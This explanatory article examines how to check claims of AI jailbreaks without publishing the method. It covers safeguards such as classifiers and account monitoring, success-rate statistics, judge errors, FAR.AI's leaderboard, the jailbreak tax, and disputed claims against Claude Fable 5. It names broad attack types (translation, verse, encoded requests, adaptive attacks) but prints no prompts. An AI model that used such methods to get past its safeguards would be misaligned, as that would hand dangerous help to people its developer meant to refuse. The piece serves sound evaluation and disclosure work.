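# How to verify a jailbreak claim without disclosing the method

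## Why researchers withhold jailbreaks and who needs convincing

A jailbreak is a way of prompting an AI model that gets past its safeguards, so that it gives help its developer meant it to refuse. Academics, security professionals, hobbyists and criminals all look for jailbreaks, and people who find one often announce it without publishing the prompts or giving others any way to check the claim. Several techniques, some nearly as simple as a sealed envelope and others based on modern cryptography, let a claimant (the person or group that says it has a jailbreak) support the claim while keeping the method secret. How well they work depends on which safeguards the jailbreak got past and who needs to be convinced.

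### How developers protect a hosted model

A hosted model runs on computers its developer controls, and users reach it through a website, an app or a programming interface. The developer can therefore put checks around the model as well as inside it. A safeguard is any such check that stops the model from giving prohibited help.

Refusal training changes the model itself. The developer shows the model thousands of requests it should not answer and uses reinforcement learning to reward the responses the developer wants, until the model also refuses new forbidden requests. The Indian Express describes the method as only partly effective.

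Classifiers are smaller AI systems, separate from the model, that read its traffic and block what looks dangerous. An input classifier reads the user's prompt, and an output classifier reads the answer as the model produces it. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, a paper from the AI developer Anthropic, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found that this arrangement is weak against answers that look harmless until they are read beside the question. They built an exchange classifier, which reads the two together. When they invited people to attack both designs, 13 high-risk attacks succeeded in 695,000 queries against the older design, and 2 succeeded in 226,000 against the exchange classifier. The exchange classifier also took about 50 percent more computation to run, so in a later version a lighter classifier screened all traffic and passed roughly a tenth of it to a stronger one.

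Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a deliberate "safety margin" around the company's model Claude Fable 5. Its classifiers block many requests that are probably benign so that fewer dangerous ones get through. This margin complicates jailbreak claims, because a prompt can get past a classifier and still obtain nothing useful to an attacker.

Developers also monitor accounts, though much of this monitoring happens after the fact. They also ban accounts that break their terms. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) lists offline detection and disruption of threats alongside trained refusals and classifiers, and describes a stricter boundary for accounts OpenAI rates as higher risk. A jailbreak that works once from a new account may therefore stop working within a week of heavy use.

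### Universal and narrow jailbreaks

A narrow jailbreak unlocks one behaviour. A universal jailbreak works on a wide range of prohibited requests, which makes it far more useful to someone whose project has many steps. Anthropic also distinguishes minor jailbreaks, which reach only into the safety margin.

Researchers have not settled on a threshold for calling a jailbreak "universal". Cunningham and colleagues use the word for a strategy that consistently succeeds on a majority of the target queries in one domain, such as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit that tests models, requires success on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain (*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026). A technique that works on 60 percent of requests would meet the first definition but not the second. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026),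 from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), gives no percentage but requires the same added text to work across many different requests, possibly in unrelated domains.

Universal jailbreaks are much easier to find on some models than on others. FAR.AI ran the same automated attacks against four leading models and found hundreds of reliable jailbreaks for the two weakest and none for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It estimated that an attacker with its tools could break SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5 in every domain it tested for $58, but would need more than $14,000 to find a universal jailbreak for either of the strongest models. FAR.AI's failure to jailbreak those two models covers only the attacks it tried. Within a week, Barton-Cooper and FAR.AI's chief executive, Gleave, mentioned a universal jailbreak that had gotten GPT-5.6 Sol to assist with cyberattacks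 (*AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, 2026).

### Why finders keep the method back

A jailbreak is usually text, so anyone who reads it can use it until the developer changes the safeguards. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that posting a powerful one openly is unsafe because malicious users could extract dangerous information before a fix. They point to reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains members to jailbreak AI models for help with weapons and attack plans.

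Anthropic published a draft severity scale for cyber jailbreaks (those that unlock help with hacking) that applies the same reasoning. The scale adds up four component scores, one of which is discoverability, or how easily an attacker can obtain the technique. A technique that a trusted reporter keeps confidential scores zero for discoverability, and a public one gets the full score. Publishing a jailbreak can therefore raise its severity score even if nothing else about it changes.

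Some researchers withhold prompts even when the general approach is common knowledge. *ADVERSA* (2026), a study of how safeguards hold up over long conversations, names the broad strategies that worked, all already in the literature, but omits the exact wording. It says precise templates could help hostile users without a matching benefit to research. Other researchers can ask the author for the full material.

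The Indian Express reports that some people hoard new jailbreaks so that they can use them before companies close the loophole. Other people are bound by contract. OpenAI and Anthropic run bounty programmes that pay outsiders for reporting jailbreaks related to weapons of mass destruction, and both require a non-disclosure agreement. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, Anthropic's terms cover even jailbreaks that the company has already fixed. Someone who has no jailbreak can also claim to be withholding one for public safety. Outsiders cannot tell these cases apart, so a good reason for withholding a jailbreak is not evidence that one exists.

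### What secrecy costs

Other researchers cannot rerun a test whose prompts they do not have. *ADVERSA* offers release on request, which helps a little but lets the claimant choose who checks the work.

The public and its representatives are also worse off. Barton-Cooper and Gleave complain that non-disclosure agreements hide how large the misuse risk is and how quickly developers respond to it. Developers also grade the severity of reported jailbreaks themselves, often using rubrics that outsiders can't read, and have a commercial interest in grading them low. Barton-Cooper and Gleave are hardly neutral, since they are finders who have had frustrating dealings with developers, but the terms they quote from the bounty programmes support their complaint about secrecy.

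Other developers may have the most immediate need to know, because a technique that works on one model may work on several. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 systems for reporting flaws in AI and found that recipients do not pass reports on by default. The finder has to notify each affected company separately, through forms that range from 7 to 53 fields. A finder who has signed one developer's non-disclosure agreement may not know whether it permits notifying the others. An attacker whom one model refuses can try another, so a fix at one company may protect very few people.

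Most of these drawbacks come from withholding a jailbreak permanently, whereas publishing it is most dangerous before a fix. Cybersecurity's usual compromise is therefore coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the affected developers first and publishes after a fix or an agreed period. How well this works for AI depends partly on how quickly developers can fix a jailbreak. Google has argued that such fixes take long-term effort across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples.

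### Arrow's information paradox

Arrow (1962) described a version of this problem in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*. He identified a "fundamental paradox" in the demand for information. A buyer cannot know what information is worth until he has it, and by then "he has in effect acquired it without cost". A seller who explains his discovery therefore has nothing left to sell, but if he refuses to explain it, he is asking the buyer to pay for something unseen.

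If property rights let the seller control how others use the information, as a patent does, he can show it and still charge for it. Arrow thought such protection would always be incomplete. Where it was missing, he expected buyers to use a rough guide, such as the average value of similar information in the past. Good and bad discoveries then tend to sell for the same price.

Jailbreaks fit this description closely. Anyone who reads the prompt has all of it, and the finder can hardly enforce property rights in a paragraph of text. A developer could read the prompt, fix the flaw and pay nothing. Software security has had a similar problem. Miller (2007) observed in *The Legitimate Vulnerability Market* that researchers had begun to sell attacks on undiscovered software flaws as a lawful source of income, and that peculiarities of the market made this hard to do fairly. Bounty programmes ease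 the problem because the developer promises a reward before seeing the submission, but the developer also decides whether the submission qualifies, so the finder still has to trust the buyer. People who cannot inspect a claim tend to judge it by the claimant's record, a counterpart to Arrow's rough guide that favours established names over a newcomer with a real finding.

The comparison with Arrow's buyer is imperfect, mainly because many claimants want to be believed more than they want to be paid. They may want credit, a quick repair, or for the public to stop relying on a weak safeguard. Belief also requires less information than a sale. Arrow's buyer needed the content of the invention, whereas a legislator may only need to know that a jailbreak exists and how much it unlocks. A claimant can in principle establish both without revealing the method.

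Unfixed jailbreaks are also an exception to Arrow's view that society benefits most from distributing information freely once it exists and costs nothing to transmit. Each additional reader adds to the risk for people who had no part in the exchange, so giving the method away makes sense only if the recipients can repair the flaw.

Unlike Arrow's inventor, someone who reports a jailbreak may be unable to demonstrate it later. Once the developer of a hosted model changes its safeguards, outsiders can no longer run the prompt against the old version, so a claimant who reports first and seeks recognition later needs evidence from before the fix.

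### Four audiences and what each needs

To decide what to repair and how urgently, the developer needs the method, or at least enough examples to reproduce the failure, along with the exact model version and the route of access. Longpre and colleagues found that most reporting forms do not collect all of these details. Keeping the method secret from the developer does little to protect anyone. The harder task is often getting the developer to consider the report. Barton-Cooper reported a universal jailbreak to SpaceXAI, then called xAI, in October 2025, with screenshots and redacted evidence of guidance on building a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply.

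A government deciding whether to intervene, and how forcefully, needs to know how severe a jailbreak is. Proof that one exists is of little use on its own, because even Anthropic considers a fully robust model probably impossible. CNAS proposes that US agencies reproduce each reported attack, try it on other companies' models, and rate its severity by its breadth, whether it holds up over long or autonomous tasks, the danger of what it unlocks, and how many people could obtain it. The response would then depend on the rating. No agreed standard of this kind existed in June 2026, when US export controls led Anthropic to suspend Claude Fable 5 over a bypass whose severity was in dispute.

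Fellow researchers want to know whether the result holds and why the safeguard failed. They need the test requests, the number of attempts and the rule for judging success, and ideally the prompts as well. They will be the least satisfied by evidence that hides the method, because even conclusive proof that a jailbreak works doesn't show them how to defend against it.

Members of the public mostly have to decide how far to trust a product and its maker's assurances. They have no use for the jailbreak method, and few of them could tell a dangerous chemistry answer from a plausible wrong one. Comparisons between models are more useful to them. FAR.AI's dollar figures are one attempt at such a comparison, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearinghouse to publish how frequent and severe each model's jailbreaks are and how long each developer takes to fix them. The public still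 has to trust whoever saw the attacks and compiled the figures.

### Five ways to back a claim

A claimant who keeps the method secret can offer five main kinds of evidence. An announcement or redacted paper describes the result but omits the prompts. A dated commitment fixes a hidden write-up, which the claimant can reveal later but cannot change. In a blind test, the verifier (whoever checks the claim) chooses requests the claimant has not seen and examines the answers the jailbreak obtains. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a precise statement about the jailbreak is true without revealing anything else, and secure hardware can sometimes do a similar job. Under private review, a trusted third party sees the full method and reports its verdict to everyone else. Any of the five can accompany coordinated disclosure, which determines when the secrecy ends and who learns the method first.

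## What a jailbreak claim asserts

Someone who says "I have a highly effective jailbreak" is asserting at least six things: that the jailbreak exists, that it works on a particular version of a model with its deployed safeguards running, that it works often, that it works on a broad range of requests, that the answers it obtains are correct and useful, and that the claimant had it by a certain date. Evidence for one of these may do little to support the others. For example, a genuine transcript can show that a jailbreak exists, but not whether it works one time in two or one time in a thousand.

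### What would refute each assertion

| Assertion | Observation that would refute it |
|---|---|
| It exists | The answers offered as proof contain nothing prohibited when read in full, or the model gives the same answers without the jailbreak |
| It works on the named version as deployed | The same prompts fail on that version through the route customers use, for example because a classifier blocks them |
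| It works often | In a fresh run of attempts, the share of successes falls well below the share claimed |
| It works broadly | It fails on most requests that someone else picks from the same domain |
| Its answers are correct and useful | An expert finds errors that would defeat the purpose, or finds the same help readily available elsewhere |
| The claimant had it by the stated date | The supporting record turns out to be newer than the date claimed |

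Existence is a special case because one success proves it, but outsiders' failures can't disprove it, since they may have tried the wrong prompts. The first row of the table therefore refutes the claimant's evidence but not the claim. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes adversarial testing that serves as an "existence proof" from testing that produces measurements. A claimant who calls a jailbreak "highly effective" is reporting a measurement, which takes much more evidence than proving that the jailbreak exists.

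The version and its safeguards matter because a technique can work on a model and still fail against the product. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied 28 jailbreaks at Anthropic. Most came from experienced testers who had attacked deployed safeguards, but most of the 28 do not defeat the company's current classifiers. The date must be established separately, from records kept outside the model, such as a dated commitment.

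### Attack success rate

Claimants usually express "often" and "broadly" as one number, the attack success rate. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, give a common definition. Take a set of n requests and allow up to k attempts at each. A judge, which may be a person or a program, marks every answer as a success or a failure. Then:

attack success rate = (requests with at least one success in k attempts) ÷ n

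The rate counts a request as a success if any of its k attempts works, so it depends heavily on k. Suppose a jailbreak has a 10 percent chance of working on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. The chance that ten attempts all fail is 0.9^10, or about 35 percent, so the chance of at least one success is about 65 percent. With 22 attempts, it is about 90 percent. A claimant could truthfully report 10, 65 or 90 percent for the same jailbreak by setting k to 1, 10 or 22.

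If a jailbreak has a chance p of success on a single attempt, its chance of success within k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. This formula applies to one request at a time. A jailbreak that always works on one request in ten and never works on the other nine averages 10 percent per attempt, but extra attempts add nothing. A reader therefore can't convert a published rate from one value of k to another without knowing how success varies between requests. Chouldechova and colleagues saw this effect in Meta's Llama 2 models. Making the answers more random left the single-attempt rate near 20 percent in most settings, but the rate for the best of 49 attempts rose because more requests went from almost no chance of success to a small one.

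Comparisons that ignore k, the number of attempts per request, can be badly misleading. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a published study that reported success rates of 89 percent for its own method and 31 percent for a rival. The first figure came from the best of 392 answers per request and the second from a single answer. A method with a 1 percent chance of success per attempt has a 98 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 392 independent attempts. When Nguyen and colleagues changed the number and arrangement of attempts for two attacks on one model, one attack went from leading by 32 points to trailing by 50.

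Repeating a request can also succeed without any jailbreak. When Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 unmodified requests to a small Llama 2 model 50 times each, with the randomness turned up, 83 percent of them apparently succeeded at least once. The best jailbreak in an earlier comparison on the same model had scored 88 percent, although with a different judge. The choice of requests probably raised the 83 percent figure. All of them were supposed to be prohibited, but of the ten about political activities, Chouldechova and colleagues found that one clearly violated OpenAI's policy, seven were borderline and two were plainly acceptable.

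A claimant should therefore report how the model responds to the same requests without the jailbreak, given the same number of attempts. *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement*, from the industry consortium MLCommons, describes a benchmark that scores each model with and without attacks, using the same judge both times, and reports the difference. For text models, the average safety score fell by about 20 percentage points under attack.

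Llama 2 was released in 2023, and the researchers could query it as often as they liked. On a hosted model, each extra attempt costs money and gives the developer another chance to notice the account. A jailbreak that needs 50 attempts is much less useful there than one that works the first time, even if both have the same reported success rate.

### Errors by the judge

In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) tried to reproduce a published 43 percent success rate against OpenAI's GPT-4. The attack was to translate requests into another language, and the paper reporting it had shown the beginning of an answer that looked like instructions for a bomb. Souly and colleagues found that the answers they obtained were mostly vacuous or incoherent, and that GPT-4's full answers about explosives contained nothing anyone could act on.

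The underlying problem was how researchers counted successes. Many used a program that searches for refusal phrases and marks every answer without one as a success, even if the answer is nonsense or off topic.

Souly and colleagues paid five people to rate how far the jailbreak had succeeded in each of 1,361 answers, then compared these ratings with those of automated judges. On a scale from 0 to 1, checking for refusal phrases overstated success by 0.48 on average, while OpenAI's moderation tool understated it by 0.16. Their own judge, StrongREJECT, scores a refusal as zero and otherwise averages two ratings, for how specific and how convincing the answer is. Its scores came within about 0.02 of the human ratings on average.

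More than two years later, Nguyen and colleagues found much the same weakness. They tested eight attacks on three small models that anyone can download. Translation attacks succeeded in 96.0 percent of cases when scored by a check for refusal phrases, but in only 2.7 percent when scored by an AI judge using StrongREJECT's criteria. The researchers then read one model's final answers to the 50 requests and found that 31 only translated the request back into English.

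The AI judge was sometimes more lenient. A third judge, a classifier trained on human preferences, gave the translation attacks 62.7 percent, but it gave another attack zero where the AI judge gave 37.3 percent. Nguyen and colleagues had no independent human labels for these answers, so their results show that the judges disagree but not which one is right.

Even a fairly accurate judge can create differences that do not exist. Chouldechova and colleagues express the rate a judge will report, on average, as:

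reported rate = (share of real successes the judge catches × true rate) + (share of failures it wrongly passes × (1 − true rate))

In their example, attacks on two models truly succeed half the time, and the judge is right about 80 percent of the answers from each. Its verdicts give a success rate of 46 percent for one model and 60 percent for the other. This happens if the judge catches 76 percent of real successes and counts 16 percent of failures as successes on the first model, but catches 90 percent and miscounts 30 percent on the second. Overall accuracy doesn't show this difference, so a claimant needs to report the rates of both kinds of error, ideally for the model and the jailbreak in question.

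### FAR.AI's leaderboard

FAR.AI's comparison of four leading models, published in July 2026, tests for breadth more carefully than most. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), who give the technical details in *AI Security Leaderboard*, combined 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, largely adapted from public sources, into 1,500 attacks. They drew 1,000 of the combinations at random, and one experienced tester specified the other 500 by hand.

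The team prepared 72 requests in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half are technical questions, each reviewed by two outside experts, and the other half are openly harmful. Running every attack on every request would have cost too much, so the team tested attacks in three stages. An attack first had to work on four of eight requests in a domain, then on half of 24 new ones. To count as universal, it had to work on 75 percent of all 72. The team tested Gemini 3.1 Pro in the week of June 29 and the other three models in the week of July 13.

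| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 hand-built attacks | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |

Expertise made a large difference. Against Grok 4.5, about 6 percent of the random attacks passed, compared with 77 percent of the hand-built ones, although both were made from the same building blocks.

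These totals count any attack that was universal in at least one domain, so Grok's large total does not mean that a universal jailbreak was found in every domain. Neither search found one for Grok in biology. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI's announcement, said that $58 was enough to get harmful information from Grok in every domain, which goes further than the technical results. It also put the cost for Grok in cyber at $24, whereas the technical report estimates $206.

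FAR.AI used an AI judge and checked it against its staff's labels for 600 answers. The judge counted 2.3 percent of failures as successes and missed 23.6 percent of successes. If those errors were spread evenly, a jailbreak that worked on 75 percent of requests would score about 58 percent and miss the threshold. The totals for Grok and Gemini are therefore probably too low.

Missed successes are a less likely explanation for the two zeros. The staff also labelled 200 answers from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, earlier models from the same two developers, and found no real successes after a second review. They did not repeat this check on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

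### Why finding none does not show that none exists

Timm and colleagues calculated the figure of more than $14,000 from a search that found no working combinations. If 3 in every 1,000 combinations worked, a search of 1,000 random ones would still miss them all about 5 percent of the time. The team could therefore say with 95 percent confidence that working combinations were no more common than that, and estimate what an attacker would spend on finding one. The real cost of this kind of search could be far higher, or unlimited if no combination works, though an attacker with a better method might pay less.

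Three in a thousand is also a large number here, because FAR.AI's building blocks allow more than 100 million combinations. Roughly 300,000 of them could work even though a random search found none. An expert's best guesses at hand-built attacks also failed, which makes this less plausible but does not rule it out.

FAR.AI also excluded attacks that adapt to the model's responses, because they would have been too expensive to run at this scale. Zhu and colleagues tested one such attack against Anthropic's classifiers. On three earlier Claude models, 92 to 100 percent of its attempts at 25 harmful biology requests got past the classifier. This result does not contradict FAR.AI's, which concerned other models and attacks, but it shows that a search without adaptive attacks can miss highly effective ones. The universal jailbreak that Barton-Cooper and Gleave mentioned for GPT-5.6 Sol shows this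 more directly.

When the method is secret, a developer cannot refute the claim by saying that its own tests found nothing. It can only report how it tested and how thoroughly, and the claimant still has to supply evidence for the claim.

### Whether the answers are any good

A jailbreak can get past every safeguard and still leave the attacker with bad advice. Souly and colleagues suspected that jailbreaks make models less capable, so they applied 37 of them to a model that had no safety training and would answer without one. The jailbreaks that were best at getting other models to comply tended to make this model's answers worse. The researchers saw the same pattern when they gave GPT-4o harmless exam questions with the jailbreaks applied.

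Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, turned this loss into a measure. Checking whether a bomb design is correct takes rare expertise, so they trained or instructed models to refuse harmless questions in mathematics and biology, then used jailbreaks to get the answers. They defined the loss as:

jailbreak tax = (normal accuracy − accuracy when jailbroken) ÷ normal accuracy

If a model normally gets 80 percent of questions right and gets 60 percent right when jailbroken, the tax is 25 percent. The calculation covers only questions the jailbroken model answered, so refusals don't count as mistakes.

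The jailbreak tax, which is the accuracy a model loses when it is jailbroken, varied from almost nothing to 92 percent. It had no clear relationship with how often a jailbreak succeeded, so a high attack success rate is poor evidence that the answers are good. Larger models in the Llama 3.1 family did not have a lower tax than smaller ones.

Newer models seem to lose much less accuracy when jailbroken. Zhu and colleagues tried their 28 jailbreaks on five sets of biology questions. Claude Haiku 4.5, the least capable model they tested, lost 33.1 percent of its accuracy on average, while Claude Opus 4.6 at its longest reasoning setting lost 7.7 percent. Many of the jailbreaks disguise the request in a code, which the weaker models often failed to decode. Losses were larger on tasks that needed more reasoning, and averaged 40 percent in a preliminary test where the model had to carry out a longer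 task by itself.

These results come from one company's models and from harmless multiple-choice questions. Zhu and colleagues also tried ten ways of asking and kept the best score for each jailbreak, as a determined attacker might. They conclude that developers should not count on jailbreaks to make their models less capable, which seems right for the strongest models. Presuming that a jailbroken model is talking nonsense is now much less reasonable than it was in 2024, though a claimant still has to show that the particular answers are correct.

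Correct answers may still provide no uplift, meaning help beyond what other available tools already give. StrongREJECT, for example, uses questions that a person with internet access could answer well within an hour, both for safety and to make grading easier. A jailbreak with a perfect score has obtained good answers to prohibited requests, but the attacker could have found the same information with a search engine. FAR.AI did not directly measure accuracy or uplift either. Establishing uplift requires comparing the answers with what an attacker could get elsewhere, including from other AI models. Disputes about a jailbreak's severity often begin with this comparison.

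## Announcements and papers that leave out the prompts

A bare announcement is the weakest support a claimant can offer. On July 24, 2026, the anonymous jailbreaker known as Pliny the Liberator announced a jailbreak that he said worked on all the leading AI models. He withheld the method and invited experts to ask him for details.

An announcement like this asserts that a jailbreak exists but is vague about everything else. "All leading models" leaves open which versions Pliny tested and whether their classifiers were running. "Effective" implies that the jailbreak works often, but the post gives no success rate or number of attempts. Readers also can't tell how many kinds of prohibited request the jailbreak unlocks or whether the answers are correct. The date of the post shows when he made the claim, but doesn't show that he had a working jailbreak by then.

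If an expert accepted the invitation, saw the method and reported the result, outsiders would have that expert's word as well as Pliny's. Without such a report, they have to decide how much to believe him based on what they know about him and about jailbreaks in general.

### Reputation as evidence

Bayes' rule shows how much an announcement should change someone's mind. It needs three numbers: the prior, which is how likely the reader thought it was that the claimant had such a jailbreak before hearing the announcement; A, the chance that someone who has one announces it; and B, the chance that someone who does not have one announces it anyway. Then:

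belief after the announcement = (prior × A) ÷ (prior × A + (1 − prior) × B)

Suppose, for illustration, that of 100 people who might make such a claim, 20 have the jailbreak and 80 do not. If 90 percent of the first group and 30 percent of the second announce one, there will be 18 true announcements and 24 false ones. An announcement should then raise a reader's confidence in the claim from 20 percent to about 43 percent, because 18 of the 42 announcements are true.

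B covers honest mistakes as well as lies. Someone who counts every answer without a refusal phrase as a success may sincerely announce a jailbreak that produces nonsense, so B stays above zero even for people with a reputation for honesty.

The next table changes one number at a time. These figures are illustrative too.

| Situation | Prior | A | B | Belief after the announcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
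| Starting example | 20% | 90% | 30% | 43% |
| The target is much harder to jailbreak | 5% | 90% | 30% | 14% |
| People without a jailbreak expect experts to expose them | 20% | 90% | 10% | 69% |
| The claimant almost never announces anything false | 20% | 90% | 5% | 82% |
| False claims bring plenty of attention and little penalty | 20% | 90% | 60% | 27% |
| People announce whether or not they have anything | 20% | 90% | 90% | 20% |

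In the last row the announcement is worthless, because people without a jailbreak are just as likely to make it.

How confident a reader needs to be depends on the decision. A developer can ask a claimant for the prompts and test them in a few hours, which is worth doing even at 14 percent confidence. A government considering whether to take a model off the market would need to be much more than 43 percent confident.

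### Base rates

How plausible a jailbreak claim is before anyone checks it depends on what the claimant says he has. A claim to have jailbroken a leading model in some way is unsurprising. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on testing by the UK AI Security Institute, Davies reported a 100 percent success rate across the systems examined, although the time needed for some models had risen from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months. According to ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"*, Anthropic said in June 2026 that every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to non-universal jailbreaks and that people will probably find universal ones eventually.

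Claims of universal jailbreaks for the strongest current models deserve more initial doubt. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* notes that nobody had found one for Claude Fable 5 when it was released, and FAR.AI searched in July and found none for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Narrower jailbreaks also seem to be getting rarer. 0DIN's *one jailbreak made headlines we already had 11* reports 130 working jailbreaks for Claude Opus 4.7, 91 for Opus 4.8 and 11 for Fable 5. The article also promotes 0DIN's scanning tool, and the Fable 5 count is a minimum because Anthropic suspended the model before 0DIN had finished testing.

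Pliny's July claim covered every leading model, so its prior probability can't be higher than the prior probability that the jailbreak works on the hardest one. Even if somebody could almost certainly find such a jailbreak, the reader still has to estimate how likely it is that Pliny has it.

### Past record and the rewards of attention

Pliny's record raises the prior, because someone with his background is more likely than most to find a powerful jailbreak. Infobae's *Prometía mayor seguridad* (2026) describes his several years of finding flaws in ChatGPT, Grok and earlier Claude models, a community of more than 20,000 people on the chat platform Discord who develop jailbreaks together, and his past work with OpenAI on strengthening its safeguards. To judge whether he also has a low B, we would need to know how many of his past announcements were wrong.

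A reader who knew that independent testers had confirmed eight of his last ten comparable claims could skip most of the calculation and reasonably put the chance that the next one is true at 80 percent. Using Bayes' rule to adjust that figure for the announcement would count the announcement twice, because the tally already includes only claims he announced. Even then, his successes against older models might not carry over to models with stronger safeguards.

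Such tallies are hard to compile. Daily Security Review's *Anthropic Disputes Jailbreak Claim Against Claude Fable 5* observes that neither side in these disputes usually offers much reproducible evidence, and that the outcome tends to depend on the credibility of the institutions involved. Jailbreaks also have no established equivalent of CVE, the software industry's numbered public catalogue of known flaws.

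Attention mostly affects B. Someone with a spectacular jailbreak is already likely to announce it, so extra publicity can't raise A by much, but it can tempt many more people without a jailbreak to claim one. Pliny has a large following and has received funding from the investor Marc Andreessen, and he tends to announce quickly and in public. Dataconomy's *new openai models are jailbreaked on day 1* (2025) reports that he posted about jailbreaking OpenAI's gpt-oss models when they came out, even though OpenAI had just opened a $500,000 challenge for reporting new risks in them. He may not be seeking fame, since Infobae, citing *Time*, reports that he began sharing his techniques publicly after several companies ignored his private warnings.

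The claimant usually shares his techniques, so withholding this one is unusual. Withholding it would also make a bluff safer, since nobody could run the prompts and find that they fail. His offer to show experts restores some of the risk of being caught, though less if he decides who counts as an expert.

News coverage can make one claim look like several. Infobae's headline presented the hacking of Fable 5 in June 2026 as a fact, although the article attributed it to Pliny's own post. *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026), on the widely read security blog Schneier on Security, was equally definite. A second report adds evidence only if the reporter checked something or would not have published it if the claim were false. Coverage can also give the most vocal claimant too much credit. 0DIN named Pliny's post as the immediate cause of Fable 5's suspension that month, but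 The Decoder reports that Anthropic traced the suspension to a finding by researchers at Amazon.

A developer's denial needs the same scrutiny as the claim. A company would probably deny a damaging claim about its product whether or not it was true, so a flat denial is weak evidence. A denial is more informative if it gives specific reasons that someone else could check.

### Screenshots and selected transcripts

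People who announce a jailbreak often include screenshots, as Pliny did when he said he had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards less than two days after its release. SecurityWeek reported that he posted several, along with what he said was the model's system prompt, the hidden instructions that shape its behaviour. According to VPNCentral's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass*, Anthropic said that Fable 5 had not generated some of the outputs and that others contained publicly available general information. It also said it had found no evidence that anyone had bypassed its strongest safeguards to obtain genuinely dangerous content.

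Outsiders can't settle such a dispute from the pictures, and they can't even be sure that Fable 5 wrote the answers. When its classifiers flag a request, the system passes the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and a cropped screenshot could leave out any notice of the switch. Someone could therefore honestly mistake an Opus answer for one from Fable 5, though Anthropic's reported objection does not establish that this happened here.

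Screenshots are also easy to fake, because anyone can edit the text of a web page before capturing it. An unedited screenshot can still mislead if it leaves out earlier messages, where the claimant may have pasted in the prohibited text and asked the model to repeat it.

Technical methods can prove that a transcript is genuine, but a genuine transcript may still be a rare success. Suppose a jailbreak works on 2 percent of attempts. Someone who makes 200 attempts can expect about four successes, enough for an impressive post, and readers never see the other 196. The sample would be much more informative if, before anyone knew the results, someone else chose which attempts the claimant had to publish.

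A responsible claimant also has to hide the dangerous details, which an expert would need to judge the answer. Often only the opening is visible, and Souly and colleagues found that an answer can begin like bomb instructions but contain nothing usable. The developer may be able to find the full conversation in its records if the claimant supplies the account and the time.

The alleged system prompt is even weaker evidence. VPNCentral notes that Anthropic has not confirmed it, and that unofficial copies can be altered, incomplete or out of date. Even a genuine copy would show only that the model had disclosed its instructions, not that it had helped someone build a weapon.

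### The adversarial poetry study

A redacted paper gives readers much more to examine. *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models* (Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues, 2025) reports that models often answered prohibited requests written as verse. The team, based mainly at the Italian AI company Dexai and Sapienza University of Rome, tested 25 models from nine developers, with a single attempt per prompt so that retries did not inflate the success rates.

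The researchers wrote 20 poems by hand, in English and Italian, about weapons, hacking, manipulation and loss of control over AI. On average the poems succeeded 62 percent of the time. All 20 worked on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and none worked on OpenAI's GPT-5 nano. With so few poems, the figure for any one model is rough. For example, two poems worked on GPT-5, a rate of 10 percent, but that result is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 1 to 32 percent.

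To test whether the effect depended on their own writing, the researchers had an AI model turn 1,200 requests from an MLCommons benchmark into verse. They also ran the original requests as a baseline, which many jailbreak claims lack.

| Developer | Success rate, original requests | Success rate, verse |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 9.9% | 72.0% |
| Google | 8.9% | 65.8% |
| xAI | 11.9% | 35.0% |
| OpenAI | 1.8% | 8.7% |
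| Anthropic | 2.1% | 5.2% |
| All nine developers | 8.1% | 43.1% |

These results let a reader judge the word "universal" in the title. The verse prompts succeeded on more than half of the 1,200 requests for 12 of the 25 models, and on more than three quarters for only two. On Claude Haiku 4.5 they did worse than the originals, and the success rate fell from 2.3 to 0.6 percent. The study is good evidence of a widespread weakness, but the technique was far from universal across models by either Cunningham and colleagues' threshold or FAR.AI's.

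Bisconti and colleagues published success rates for every model and subject, the rule for judging answers, and the names of the AI judges. They withheld the poems "to maintain safety" and instead printed a harmless one about baking a cake.

The published figures are detailed enough for a reader to find mistakes in the text, which would be impossible with a bare announcement. The abstract gives increases of up to 18 times, and the introduction up to three times. The tables show an average increase of about five times, with one model, Qwen3-Max, reaching nearly 19. The discussion gives a success rate of 45 to 55 percent for Claude models on the handwritten poems, but the table lists 10, 35 and 45 percent. According to the introduction, people checked 5 percent of all outputs, but according to the methods section they checked 600 of roughly 60,000, which is 1 percent. These mistakes suggest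 hurried editing, but none of them overturns the main result.

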